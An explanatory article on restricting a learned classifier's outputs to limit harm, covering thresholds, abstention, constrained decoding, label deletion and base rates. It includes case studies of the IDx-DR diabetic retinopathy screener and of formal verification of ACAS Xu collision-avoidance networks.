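# Restricting a learned classifier's outputs to limit the harm it can cause

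## What it means to restrict a classifier's outputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories fixed in advance, called labels. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "cat", an email "spam" or a blood test "abnormal". A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from examples, often many thousands of inputs that people have labelled, and applies the rule to new inputs. The output space is the set of all answers the model can return in a given deployment.

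The designer of a classifier chooses its list of possible outputs and can shorten that list. A program that can answer only "refer" or "do not refer" about a photograph of an eye cannot prescribe a drug, insult the patient or disclose someone else's records. Designers in medicine, aviation and computer security use this property to limit the harm a model can do. How much it limits the harm depends on what happens after the model gives its answer.

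### The classifier and the deployment

A classifier is usually written as a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the output space. The label it outputs can help or harm someone only through a further step, such as a clerk opening a file, a valve shutting or a letter going out. A second function, g: Y → A, assigns each label an action from a set A, and the surrounding system (people, rules, software and equipment) carries out the action. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, equates predicting a class with acting as if the input belonged to it.

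What happens to an input x is then g(f(x)). Write h(a, x) for the harm that action a does when the input is x. However badly the model is trained, and whoever is trying to fool it, the harm from a single answer cannot exceed

max h(g(y), x), taken over every label y in Y and every input x in X.

This bound is useful because it assumes nothing about accuracy. A designer who cannot verify the inside of a neural network can still read a list of two or five actions and ask what each would do to the wrong person. The bound depends only on the worst action, so cutting a thousand labels to two lowers it only if the cut removes the label with that action. A two-label system whose "yes" fires a weapon has a far higher bound than a thousand-label system that captions holiday pictures. Inaction also counts as an action, since "do not refer" sends a patient home, and for a patient with a treatable disease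 that may be the worst action on the list.

The ceiling can also change while the model stays the same. If an organisation attaches a new action to an existing label, it changes g, and any safety argument that relied on the old g no longer holds.

An output can do harm through its content, as when a paragraph of text contains a stranger's address, a libel or working instructions for a poison. It can also do harm by being the wrong choice, as when a model returns "no" and the right answer was "yes". Restricting a classifier to a short list of outputs removes most of the harm in content, because someone can inspect every item on the list before the system goes live. Some remains, since a category name that looks harmless on the list may still insult the person it is applied to. The restriction does not reduce the harm from wrong choices. A binary verdict, an output with two possible values,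 can still be wrong for any input, and it omits any qualification that a longer answer might have included, such as a remark that the picture was blurred.

### Ways to narrow

The simplest way to restrict a classifier's outputs is to remove some of its labels. A less drastic way is to merge labels into broader ones. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the most probable one. Suppose a model assigns labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the designer merges A and B, the merged label has a probability of 0.8 and is correct whenever A or B would have been. Every input still has a correct label, but the output loses detail that the surrounding system may have needed.

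A threshold turns a numerical score into a binary verdict, which is positive if the score is above the threshold and negative if it is below. One half is the natural default, but it is right only when both kinds of error are equally harmful. If a false positive (a positive verdict on a negative input) does harm α and a false negative (a negative verdict on a positive input) does harm 1 − α, answering "positive" whenever the probability exceeds α minimizes the expected harm. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 3.8%, but a $50 payment only above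 about 23%. This policy is rational even though most of the large payments it refuses may well be honest.

Abstention lets the model decline to classify an input and hand it to someone else. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard rule for when to do so, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and c, between 0 and 0.5, to declining. If the most probable label has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should decline when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, the model then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is 0.85, answers "no" if it is 0.15, and passes the question to a person if it is 0.6.

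Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but a deployed model has only estimates. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that these are hard to get right, especially in deep neural networks, and their method trains classifiers to determine only whether the probability exceeds the threshold. Chow's rule also does not address novel inputs, which resemble nothing in the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish these from ambiguous inputs, which sit between known categories. If a dog-breed classifier splits its probability evenly between two similar terriers, Chow's rule will reject the input. But if the classifier is shown a bicycle, its probabilities over the breeds still sum to one, so some breed may well get a probability of 0.9 and the rule may accept it.

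Strictly speaking, abstention adds an output to the classifier. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) represents it by adding a rejection symbol to the label set. This extra output needs its own downstream action. If nobody reviews the declined inputs, declining has the same effect as answering "no". A stricter threshold lowers the error rate by sending more inputs to people, which creates ongoing work for them.

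Language models need a different technique because they write text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each from a large vocabulary rather than starting with a short list of outputs. Constrained decoding restricts them to a schema, a formal description of the permitted outputs, such as a single field named "verdict" whose value must be "allow" or "block". At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) explains that these blocked tokens get a probability of zero when the model converts scores to probabilities. This guarantees that the model cannot produce even the beginning of an invalid answer, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses, whereas a written instruction to "answer only allow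 or block" does not.

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that an active schema also prevents a model from making tool calls, the requests by which it operates other software. This is a defect for an engineer building an assistant, but it is much of the reason to use a schema when the aim is to limit harm. Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid these constraints, since Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, report throughput close to that of unconstrained generation.

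Restricting outputs to a schema still has two limits. First, a schema checks only form, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a response can fit its schema and still be false. Second, a schema restricts content only as much as its least restrictive field does. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines a hard constraint as a set of valid sequences, which may contain two strings or every grammatical program in a programming language. Adding a free-text "reason" field beside the verdict allows nearly all the harmful content again.

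### Deleting a label after training

Organisations often remove labels from a classifier that is already in use. Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *OSR* that this happens when online shops merge or discontinue product categories and when statistical agencies revise their industry codes. Retraining without the old label is slow and needs the original data, so engineers look for ways to edit the output instead.

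There are two ways to delete A from the earlier model, which gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One is to leave the scores alone and suppress A whenever it comes first, so this input gets no label. The other is to set A's probability to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. *Delete and Retain* (2025) recommends this second method so that nothing downstream can select the removed class. B rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, C rises to 0.4, and the system returns "B".

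The value 0.6 is the correct probability of B given that the input is not an A, so it is sensible if the shop has stopped selling A. If As keep arriving, the probability of B has risen without any new evidence for it. The deletion can also defeat an abstention rule. With a penalty of 0.45 for declining, Chow's rule requires a top probability above 0.55, so the model declines this input before the deletion and answers "B" afterwards.

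Under forced choice, a classifier must give every input one of the permitted labels, even if none fits. Peng and colleagues' results show how easily an evaluation can miss the resulting errors. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equal classes, and in one test deleted seven of the ten labels. Accuracy on the three remaining classes rose from 94.2% to 99.5%, and a model retrained from scratch on those three reached 98.2%. But both models scored zero on the seven deleted classes because neither could give a correct label, so retraining does not solve the problem. If photographs kept arriving in the original proportions, the edited model would be right about 30% of the time.

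Deleting an output leaves much of what the model learned in place. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) removed one person's output from a small face-recognition model, then ran an attack that reconstructs a face from the model itself. The deletion barely affected the reconstruction, but correcting the remaining scores as well disrupted it badly. *Machine Unlearning* claims only that this method changes how the outputs look, and guarantees nothing about the model's interior.

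Restricting people to a short list of options can also cause harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that show an expert a few candidate labels and require the expert to choose one of them. These systems can raise average accuracy, but an expert who would have chosen the right label alone will get it wrong if the system leaves that label off the list. Using data from two studies of human predictions, the paper found a trade-off between accuracy and this type of harm.

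### What errors cost when positives are rare

For a binary verdict, the average cost of errors per input is

base rate × false-negative rate × cost of a false negative + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × cost of a false positive.

The base rate is the share of inputs that really are positive. The false-negative rate is the share of real positives that the model misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags. Costs need not be monetary; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

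Take one million inputs, of which 100 are really positive, and a classifier that detects 99% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really positive | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Really negative | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are true. The precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, is therefore about 1%, even though most buyers would describe the classifier as 99% accurate. The batch contains one miss and 9,999 false alarms, whereas using no classifier would result in 100 misses. Under the cost formula, the classifier is worth using only if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true when an alarm leads to a second look at a file, but it is much less plausible when an alarm leads to an arrest.

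Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same rates for a medical test and then considered software that checks computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by attackers. Even if the software caught all 20, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were genuine. He believed security staff would soon learn to ignore such a system, though he had no measurements of how they behave.

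*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate and equals 99 in the example above. At a base rate of 1%, a ratio of 99 makes exactly half the alarms correct. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the ratio must be 9,999 for half to be correct. Rescaling a model's scores while keeping their order does not help, because Pollanen proves that it leaves the available ratios unchanged. Raising the threshold may improve the ratio but usually causes more misses. Otherwise the designer needs better evidence, or a second check on whatever the first one flags.

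### How much one answer can carry

A short list of labels also limits how much information can leave the model. One answer chosen from |Y| labels carries at most log₂|Y| bits, which is 1 bit for a binary verdict, about 2.3 for five labels, and about 10 for a thousand. A hundred tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 1,660 bits. The limit matters when the model's input contains a secret or text written by an attacker, because a single binary answer is too small to contain a password.

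The limit weakens as the classifier gives more answers. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. Adding a confidence score from 0 to 100 also weakens the limit, because a single verdict can then carry more than six bits. The limit restricts only how much information the classifier outputs, and one bit is enough to start any action that the surrounding system has attached to it.

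### Four questions for any deployment

An account of a restricted classifier should first list the outputs that remain, including abstentions, confidence scores and free-text fields as well as the named labels. It should then state what each output triggers, even if the output appears to do nothing, and who catches errors. A reviewer who sees only the flagged inputs will never find a false negative, and one who must choose from the model's own list cannot supply an answer that is missing from it. Finally, the account should state what happens to inputs that fit no label. The system may pass them to a person, leave them unlabelled or force them into the nearest category, and it will usually force them if the designer has not made a choice.

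## A medical test with two verdicts

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat it best if they find it early, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. More than 24,000 Americans lose their sight to the disease each year, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

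LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, tests for diabetic retinopathy in an ordinary doctor's office, and no doctor reads the photographs of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics of Iowa, still promotes it in AdvaMed's *The Insight Series* (2026) as the first fully autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA cleared in any specialty.

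### From camera to verdict

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The clinic's computer sends them to a server, where a program checks their focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If the photographs fail these checks, the staff member tries again. In the trial that led to the authorisation, patients received eye drops to widen their pupils after three failed attempts, followed by up to three more attempts.

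Once the photographs pass, separate detectors search them for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned program combines the results into one verdict for the patient. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how the system then sends the result to the patient's electronic health record. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the positive verdict is "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". The negative verdict includes an instruction to rescreen in 12 months.

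| Output | What the clinic should do | What can reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient to an eye specialist | The specialist's examination, if the patient attends |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Test again in 12 months | The next test, or a separate eye examination |
| Insufficient image quality | Retest at once or refer | A successful retest or the specialist's examination |

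The dividing line comes from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, which grades severity by number. Level 35 or above in either eye counts as positive, as does macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Levels 10 to 20 without oedema count as negative.

"Insufficient image quality" is an abstention. LumineticsCore abstains when the photograph is poor, whereas a model that follows Chow's rule abstains when the diagnosis is too uncertain. LumineticsCore still gives a verdict on a sharp photograph of a borderline case or of an eye with some other disease.

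The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, warns that someone whose photographs give no result even with dilated pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people without a usable result had more than mild retinopathy.

### The trial behind the authorisation

Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. IDx, as the company was then called, paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it and to the results. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

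A certified photographer also took a second set of images for each participant. These covered more than twice as much of the retina and included optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answers.

The analysis covered the 819 people who had both a verdict and a reading-centre grade. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The reported sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a test flags) was 87.2%, and the specificity (the share of disease-free patients it clears) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets agreed with the FDA, which were 85% and 82.5%. The study deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and the reported specificity corrects for this. Without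 the correction, it was 89.5%. The system gave a verdict to 96.1% of the people the reading centre could grade, although nearly a quarter needed eye drops first.

The reading centre had no completed grade for another 40 participants. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7% and its specificity to 89.8%.

The software detected the disease in everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with the most advanced form, so nearly all of the 25 people it missed were at level 35, the lowest positive grade. A near-identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity here partly to the novice operators and partly to a stricter comparison than in the laboratory study, where readers graded the same limited photographs that the software analyzed.

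### Results in routine use

The most detailed recent results come from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, in north-east Germany. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, compared the system with eye doctors' examinations of 1,716 patients seen between 2020 and 2023. The version used there returns four grades (no, mild, moderate or severe retinopathy), and the study counted moderate and severe as positive. Its published percentages imply these counts:

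| Result from IDx-DR | Patients | Of whom the doctors found more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 329 | 165 |
| Negative | 816 | 18 |
| No verdict | 571 | 130 |
| Total | 1,716 | 313 |

Precision was therefore about 50%, compared with 73% in the US trial, where a larger share of patients had the disease. Sensitivity was 90% among patients who got a verdict but only 53% among all patients, because the lower figure counts patients with the disease who got no verdict as missed. Which figure matters depends on what the clinic does with the 571 people who got no verdict. If it refers them all, it sends 295 of the 313 patients with the disease (94%) to a specialist, but specialists must examine 900 people, more than half of the total. If it sends them home, it misses 148 cases, only 18 of which received a negative verdict.

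Of the 571, staff could not photograph 98 and got incomplete sets from 35. The software rejected the photographs of the other 438, or 25.5% of all patients. That rate is far above the trial's 4%, but the hospital used no eye drops. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues studied 875 patients at the same hospital during part of the same period (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026), so their similar rejection rate of 26.1% is not independent confirmation. They barred staff from retaking rejected photographs, to keep the workflow practical.

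Their paper is more useful on why photographs failed. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a diagnosis. The mean age was 46 for patients who got a diagnosis and 61 for those whose photographs failed. One medical student's rejection rate fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable across several deployed retinopathy systems, so a clinic cannot assume it will match the trial's rate.

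Hunfeld and colleagues found that the software rated the disease as more severe than the eye doctor did in 41% of patients with a verdict, and as less severe in 4.8%. They regard overestimation as the safer error. Some of this apparent overestimation may be the doctors' error, since Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught only 33% to 73% of the cases that the ETDRS standard identifies. But the software also graded 44% of patients higher than specialists who judged the same photographs did, so errors in the doctors' examinations are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

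At a clinic where only 5% of patients have more than mild disease, precision would fall to about a third, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same as in the trial. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a Liberian study of a different device, reports a precision of 71.4% despite a specificity of 99.7%, which implies that about 1% of the patients had the disease.

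### Whether patients reach an eye doctor

A correct referral helps only if the patient sees the specialist. Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 patients screened with LumineticsCore in New Orleans (*Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*). They found the test reliable, but 29.8% of patients with a positive result did not attend their eye appointment.

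Attendance can be much lower than that. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* describes a US programme that combined IDx-DR with human graders. In that programme, 35.5% of patients followed up within three months, against 12% in a comparison group. Digital Diagnostics reports that 30.3% of patients referred after an AI examination at Stanford's clinics went to the university's eye institute, compared with 11.5% of those referred after specialists had read their photographs remotely. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the gain.

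*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomised trial at Johns Hopkins of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. The researchers assigned 81 to an immediate test with IDx-DR and referred the other 83 to an eye doctor, with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. The analysis excluded one member of the referral group who had joined another eye study by mistake.

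| | AI test at the clinic | Referral to an eye doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye examination within six months | 81 of 81 (100%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
| Completed follow-through with an eye doctor | 16 of 25 told they had disease (64%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |

The completion result is strong evidence that young people complete a test offered on the spot, which is unsurprising when the alternative is another appointment elsewhere. The follow-through figures are harder to compare because the 64% covers only young people who had just heard that they had an eye disease, while the 22% covers everyone in the referral group and counts the same 18 visits as the row above. About as many people saw an eye doctor in each group, 18 in the referral group and 16 in the AI group. None of the 18 had the disease, while all 16 had a positive verdict.

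However, many of those verdicts were wrong. A retina specialist reviewed every photograph because the FDA had not cleared the system for anyone under 22. Compared with the specialist's readings, the system had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. With 25 positives among 81 people, those rates imply that about 10 of the 25 had the disease and 15 did not.

A trial in Rwanda better isolates the effect of speed, because everyone in it had a positive result from an AI system. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of patients who were given an immediate result attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The gain was smaller than in ACCESS and only just statistically significant. Immediate results probably bring in more patients, but in both trials a large minority of those who received them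 did not attend.

### Why the task suits a binary verdict

Specialists had agreed on how to grade diabetic retinopathy and what to do at each grade long before anyone automated the test. US guidelines recommend yearly checks for people with no or mild retinopathy, and closer follow-up or treatment for anyone with more severe retinopathy. The software's two verdicts match this decision, which doctors were already making. The grading scale also gave the trial a reference standard, so the company and the FDA could state in advance what counted as an error and how many errors would be acceptable.

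The actions are also mild and easy to reverse. A false positive sends the patient to a specialist, who examines the eye before treating anything. In its summary, the FDA sees no significant risk in an unnecessary referral, because people with diabetes should have a yearly examination anyway. It considers a false negative the main risk, and accepts it because the disease usually progresses slowly and repeat tests give further chances to find it.

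This reasoning depends on the patient coming back, and the product exists largely because so many patients do not. It also depends on the retest giving a different answer. In a separate study for the FDA, operators put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 of them got the same verdict every time the test produced one. A test this consistent will usually repeat a mistake if the eye has not changed. The retest a year later protects patients mainly because retinopathy that has progressed is easier to detect.

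### What the verdict leaves out

A specialist who looks at a retinal photograph can notice any disease that shows in it. Among the 819 people in the US trial, the reading centre noted 11 with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 with drusen or pigment loss, which can indicate macular degeneration. The software did not flag 6 of the 11 or 13 of the 26. Its negative verdict rules out only diabetic retinopathy above a certain level, so it was working as designed, but a patient could easily take the verdict to mean "your eyes are fine". Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma, but they caution that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions and that the evidence for screening is weaker for glaucoma and macular degeneration than for retinopathy.

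The system has no output for eyes with some other disease, so it gives them whichever retinopathy verdict applies. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* addresses this gap by warning that patients should not rely on the test to detect any other disease. The full labelling adds that people with diabetes may be at higher risk of glaucoma and need separate screening for it. The clinic has to pass this on and persuade patients who have just had a negative result to book another eye test.

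The US verdict also omits severity. A patient at level 35 and a patient close to losing their sight get the same instruction, although the guidelines call for more frequent check-ups for the first and immediate evaluation for the second. Someone else must work out who needs the first available appointment. The verdict doesn't identify the affected eye either, because the system reports one result per patient.

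Without a score, a clinic cannot adjust the threshold to suit its own patients. Poschkamp and colleagues tested a rival product, RetCAD, whose severity score from 0 to 5 allows this adjustment. At the maker's threshold, RetCAD detected 70% of patients with more than mild disease. Lowering the threshold raised this to 94%, while specificity fell from 94% to 69%. They chose the new threshold using the same patients on whom they measured it, so it may do less well elsewhere. A fixed verdict avoids that problem and prevents a clinic from quietly raising the threshold to reduce referrals.

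The clinic must also keep unsuitable patients away from the test. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of sight. The software receives four photographs and no information about symptoms, so it may return an unqualified negative for someone with sudden floaters who needs an urgent examination. The clinic also provides the operators and eye drops, makes referrals, reminds patients who miss appointments and recalls patients a year later.

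### Who is liable for a wrong verdict

If no doctor reads the photographs, it seems unfair to blame one for misreading them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* states that the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, takes a public position consistent with this. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, it welcomes the policy of the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' association, and describes the policy as distinguishing autonomous systems by "the responsibility to manage issues of liability". Abràmoff says there that the company's work aligns with the association's recommendations.

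General US law gives doctors less protection. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, physicians must independently apply their field's standard of care regardless of an algorithm's output, and related court decisions suggest they will bear the burden of the algorithm's errors. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports that no federal statute assigns shared responsibility to AI systems that influence care. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations, and costs* (2023), Digital Diagnostics itself announces a paper, co-written by Abràmoff, on the need for liability rules to evolve.

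A contract can commit the maker to cover a clinic's losses, but it does not by itself stop an injured patient from suing the doctor. The maker's obligation is likely to be clearest when the software makes an error, such as giving a negative verdict on good photographs of a diseased eye. The maker has little reason to pay for the clinic's own mistakes, such as testing an unsuitable patient, ignoring an "insufficient quality" result or never sending the referral.

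## Five permitted instructions for avoiding an aircraft collision

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft. It chooses one of five instructions, called advisories, about once a second for as long as another aircraft is nearby, whereas LumineticsCore gives a patient one result that the clinic has days or weeks to act on. The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

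ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of designs intended to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry.

### From sensor readings to an advisory

The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, which represents repeated choices with partly random outcomes. They then had a computer work out the best advisory for each situation instead of writing the rules by hand. The aim was to prevent collisions with as few unnecessary alerts as possible. The results are stored in a lookup table, which for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), a lot for certified aircraft electronics.

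Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. One version consists of 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the compressed system performed as well as the original table in simulation.

Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
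- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two inputs determine which network runs, because there is a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values. The other five inputs go into that network, which passes them through six layers of 50 nodes and returns a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Some score is always the lowest, so the system cannot abstain.

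### Why the smaller version needed a proof

A table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can in principle check them all. A network also accepts any input between the points it was trained on, and it could match the table at all of those points and still be wrong between them. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that no number of simulations can prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults.

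The short list of outputs makes a proof feasible because engineers can express sensible behavior as a comparison of five numbers. For example, they may want to show that the network never returns "clear of conflict" in some region of inputs. A violation would be a point in that region where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories, which is a set of four simple inequalities. To show that the network always returns "strong right", they must rule out four kinds of violation, one for each other advisory that might score as low or lower, whereas with a thousand labels they would have to rule out 999.

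### One property, and how a solver checks it

Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It applies to every input that meets all of these conditions:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) is exactly head-on
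- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second

For all of them, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. The property covers 42 of the 45 networks, excluding the three for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more.

A solver checks the property by searching for an input that breaks it. Each node in the network adds up weighted values from the layer before, then applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the signs of all 300 sums are fixed, the problem consists only of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method called simplex handles well. But 300 nodes with two states each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

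Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids trying most of them. It starts with values that satisfy the linear equations but may break the ReLU rule at some nodes, and it repairs these nodes one at a time. It also calculates how far each sum can vary within the region. If a node's sum always lies between 2 and 7, for example, the node is always positive and the solver can ignore the other case. The solver splits the problem in two only after it has repaired the same node five times, making that node positive in one half and zero in the other. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

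If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property, so it is proved. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions, those values describe a specific encounter, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm the fault.

### What Reluplex found in 2017

Some earlier solvers had managed only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex made 171 checks on the 300-node ACAS Xu networks, with these results:

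| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. In the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3. Never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
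| 4. The same when the intruder is ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. The expected advisory in one particular region | 1 each | Proved for all |
| 7. Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the team planned to retrain the network. The checks were slow, taking almost eight hours of computing for property 3 and about 110 hours for property 1.

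### Faster solvers

The same networks are now a standard test in an annual competition for verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes 186 checks, which apply the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. Every solver gets 116 seconds per check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition used the same set and that three solvers settled all 186 checks, proving 139 and refuting 47. PyRAT, a French solver, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. Some of that speed comes from better hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

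The totals also imply that property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false, so the network can output a strong turn even when the vertical gap between the aircraft is large. For properties that fail, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of a violation, which is more informative than "refuted".

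A proof can be wrong if the solver makes a mistake. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results. One of their counterexamples to property 2 may have resulted from a rounding error. They reported 35 failures in 36 networks, but the 2026 results for what appear to be the same networks contain only 34, and at least five solvers proved the property for each of the other two. Modern solvers make mistakes too. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed solver gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for solvers to produce proofs of their "no violation" answers that other software could check.

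### Permitted turns that end in a collision

Even a flawless proof of property 3 is little evidence that the network prevents collisions. The property covers two aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second unless they are at different altitudes. In that time, a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees. The proof shows that the network detects the emergency, but its advisory comes too late to help.

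All ten properties concern a single run of a network, but each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the inputs to the next run. Choosing one of five advisories every second allows about 10⁴² different sequences in a minute. A gentle right turn is harmless in most of the sky, but during an encounter its safety depends on where the intruder will be a minute later, so inspecting the list of five advisories may not reveal any danger.

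Researchers therefore also study the closed loop, in which the network steers a model of the aircraft and receives the new positions as its next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that this loop never leads to a collision. They made several assumptions in the system's favour:

- the sensors are perfect
- the aircraft follows every advisory at once and exactly
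- both aircraft keep a constant speed
- the intruder flies in a straight line

An encounter counted as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. Each encounter began with the intruder outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles.

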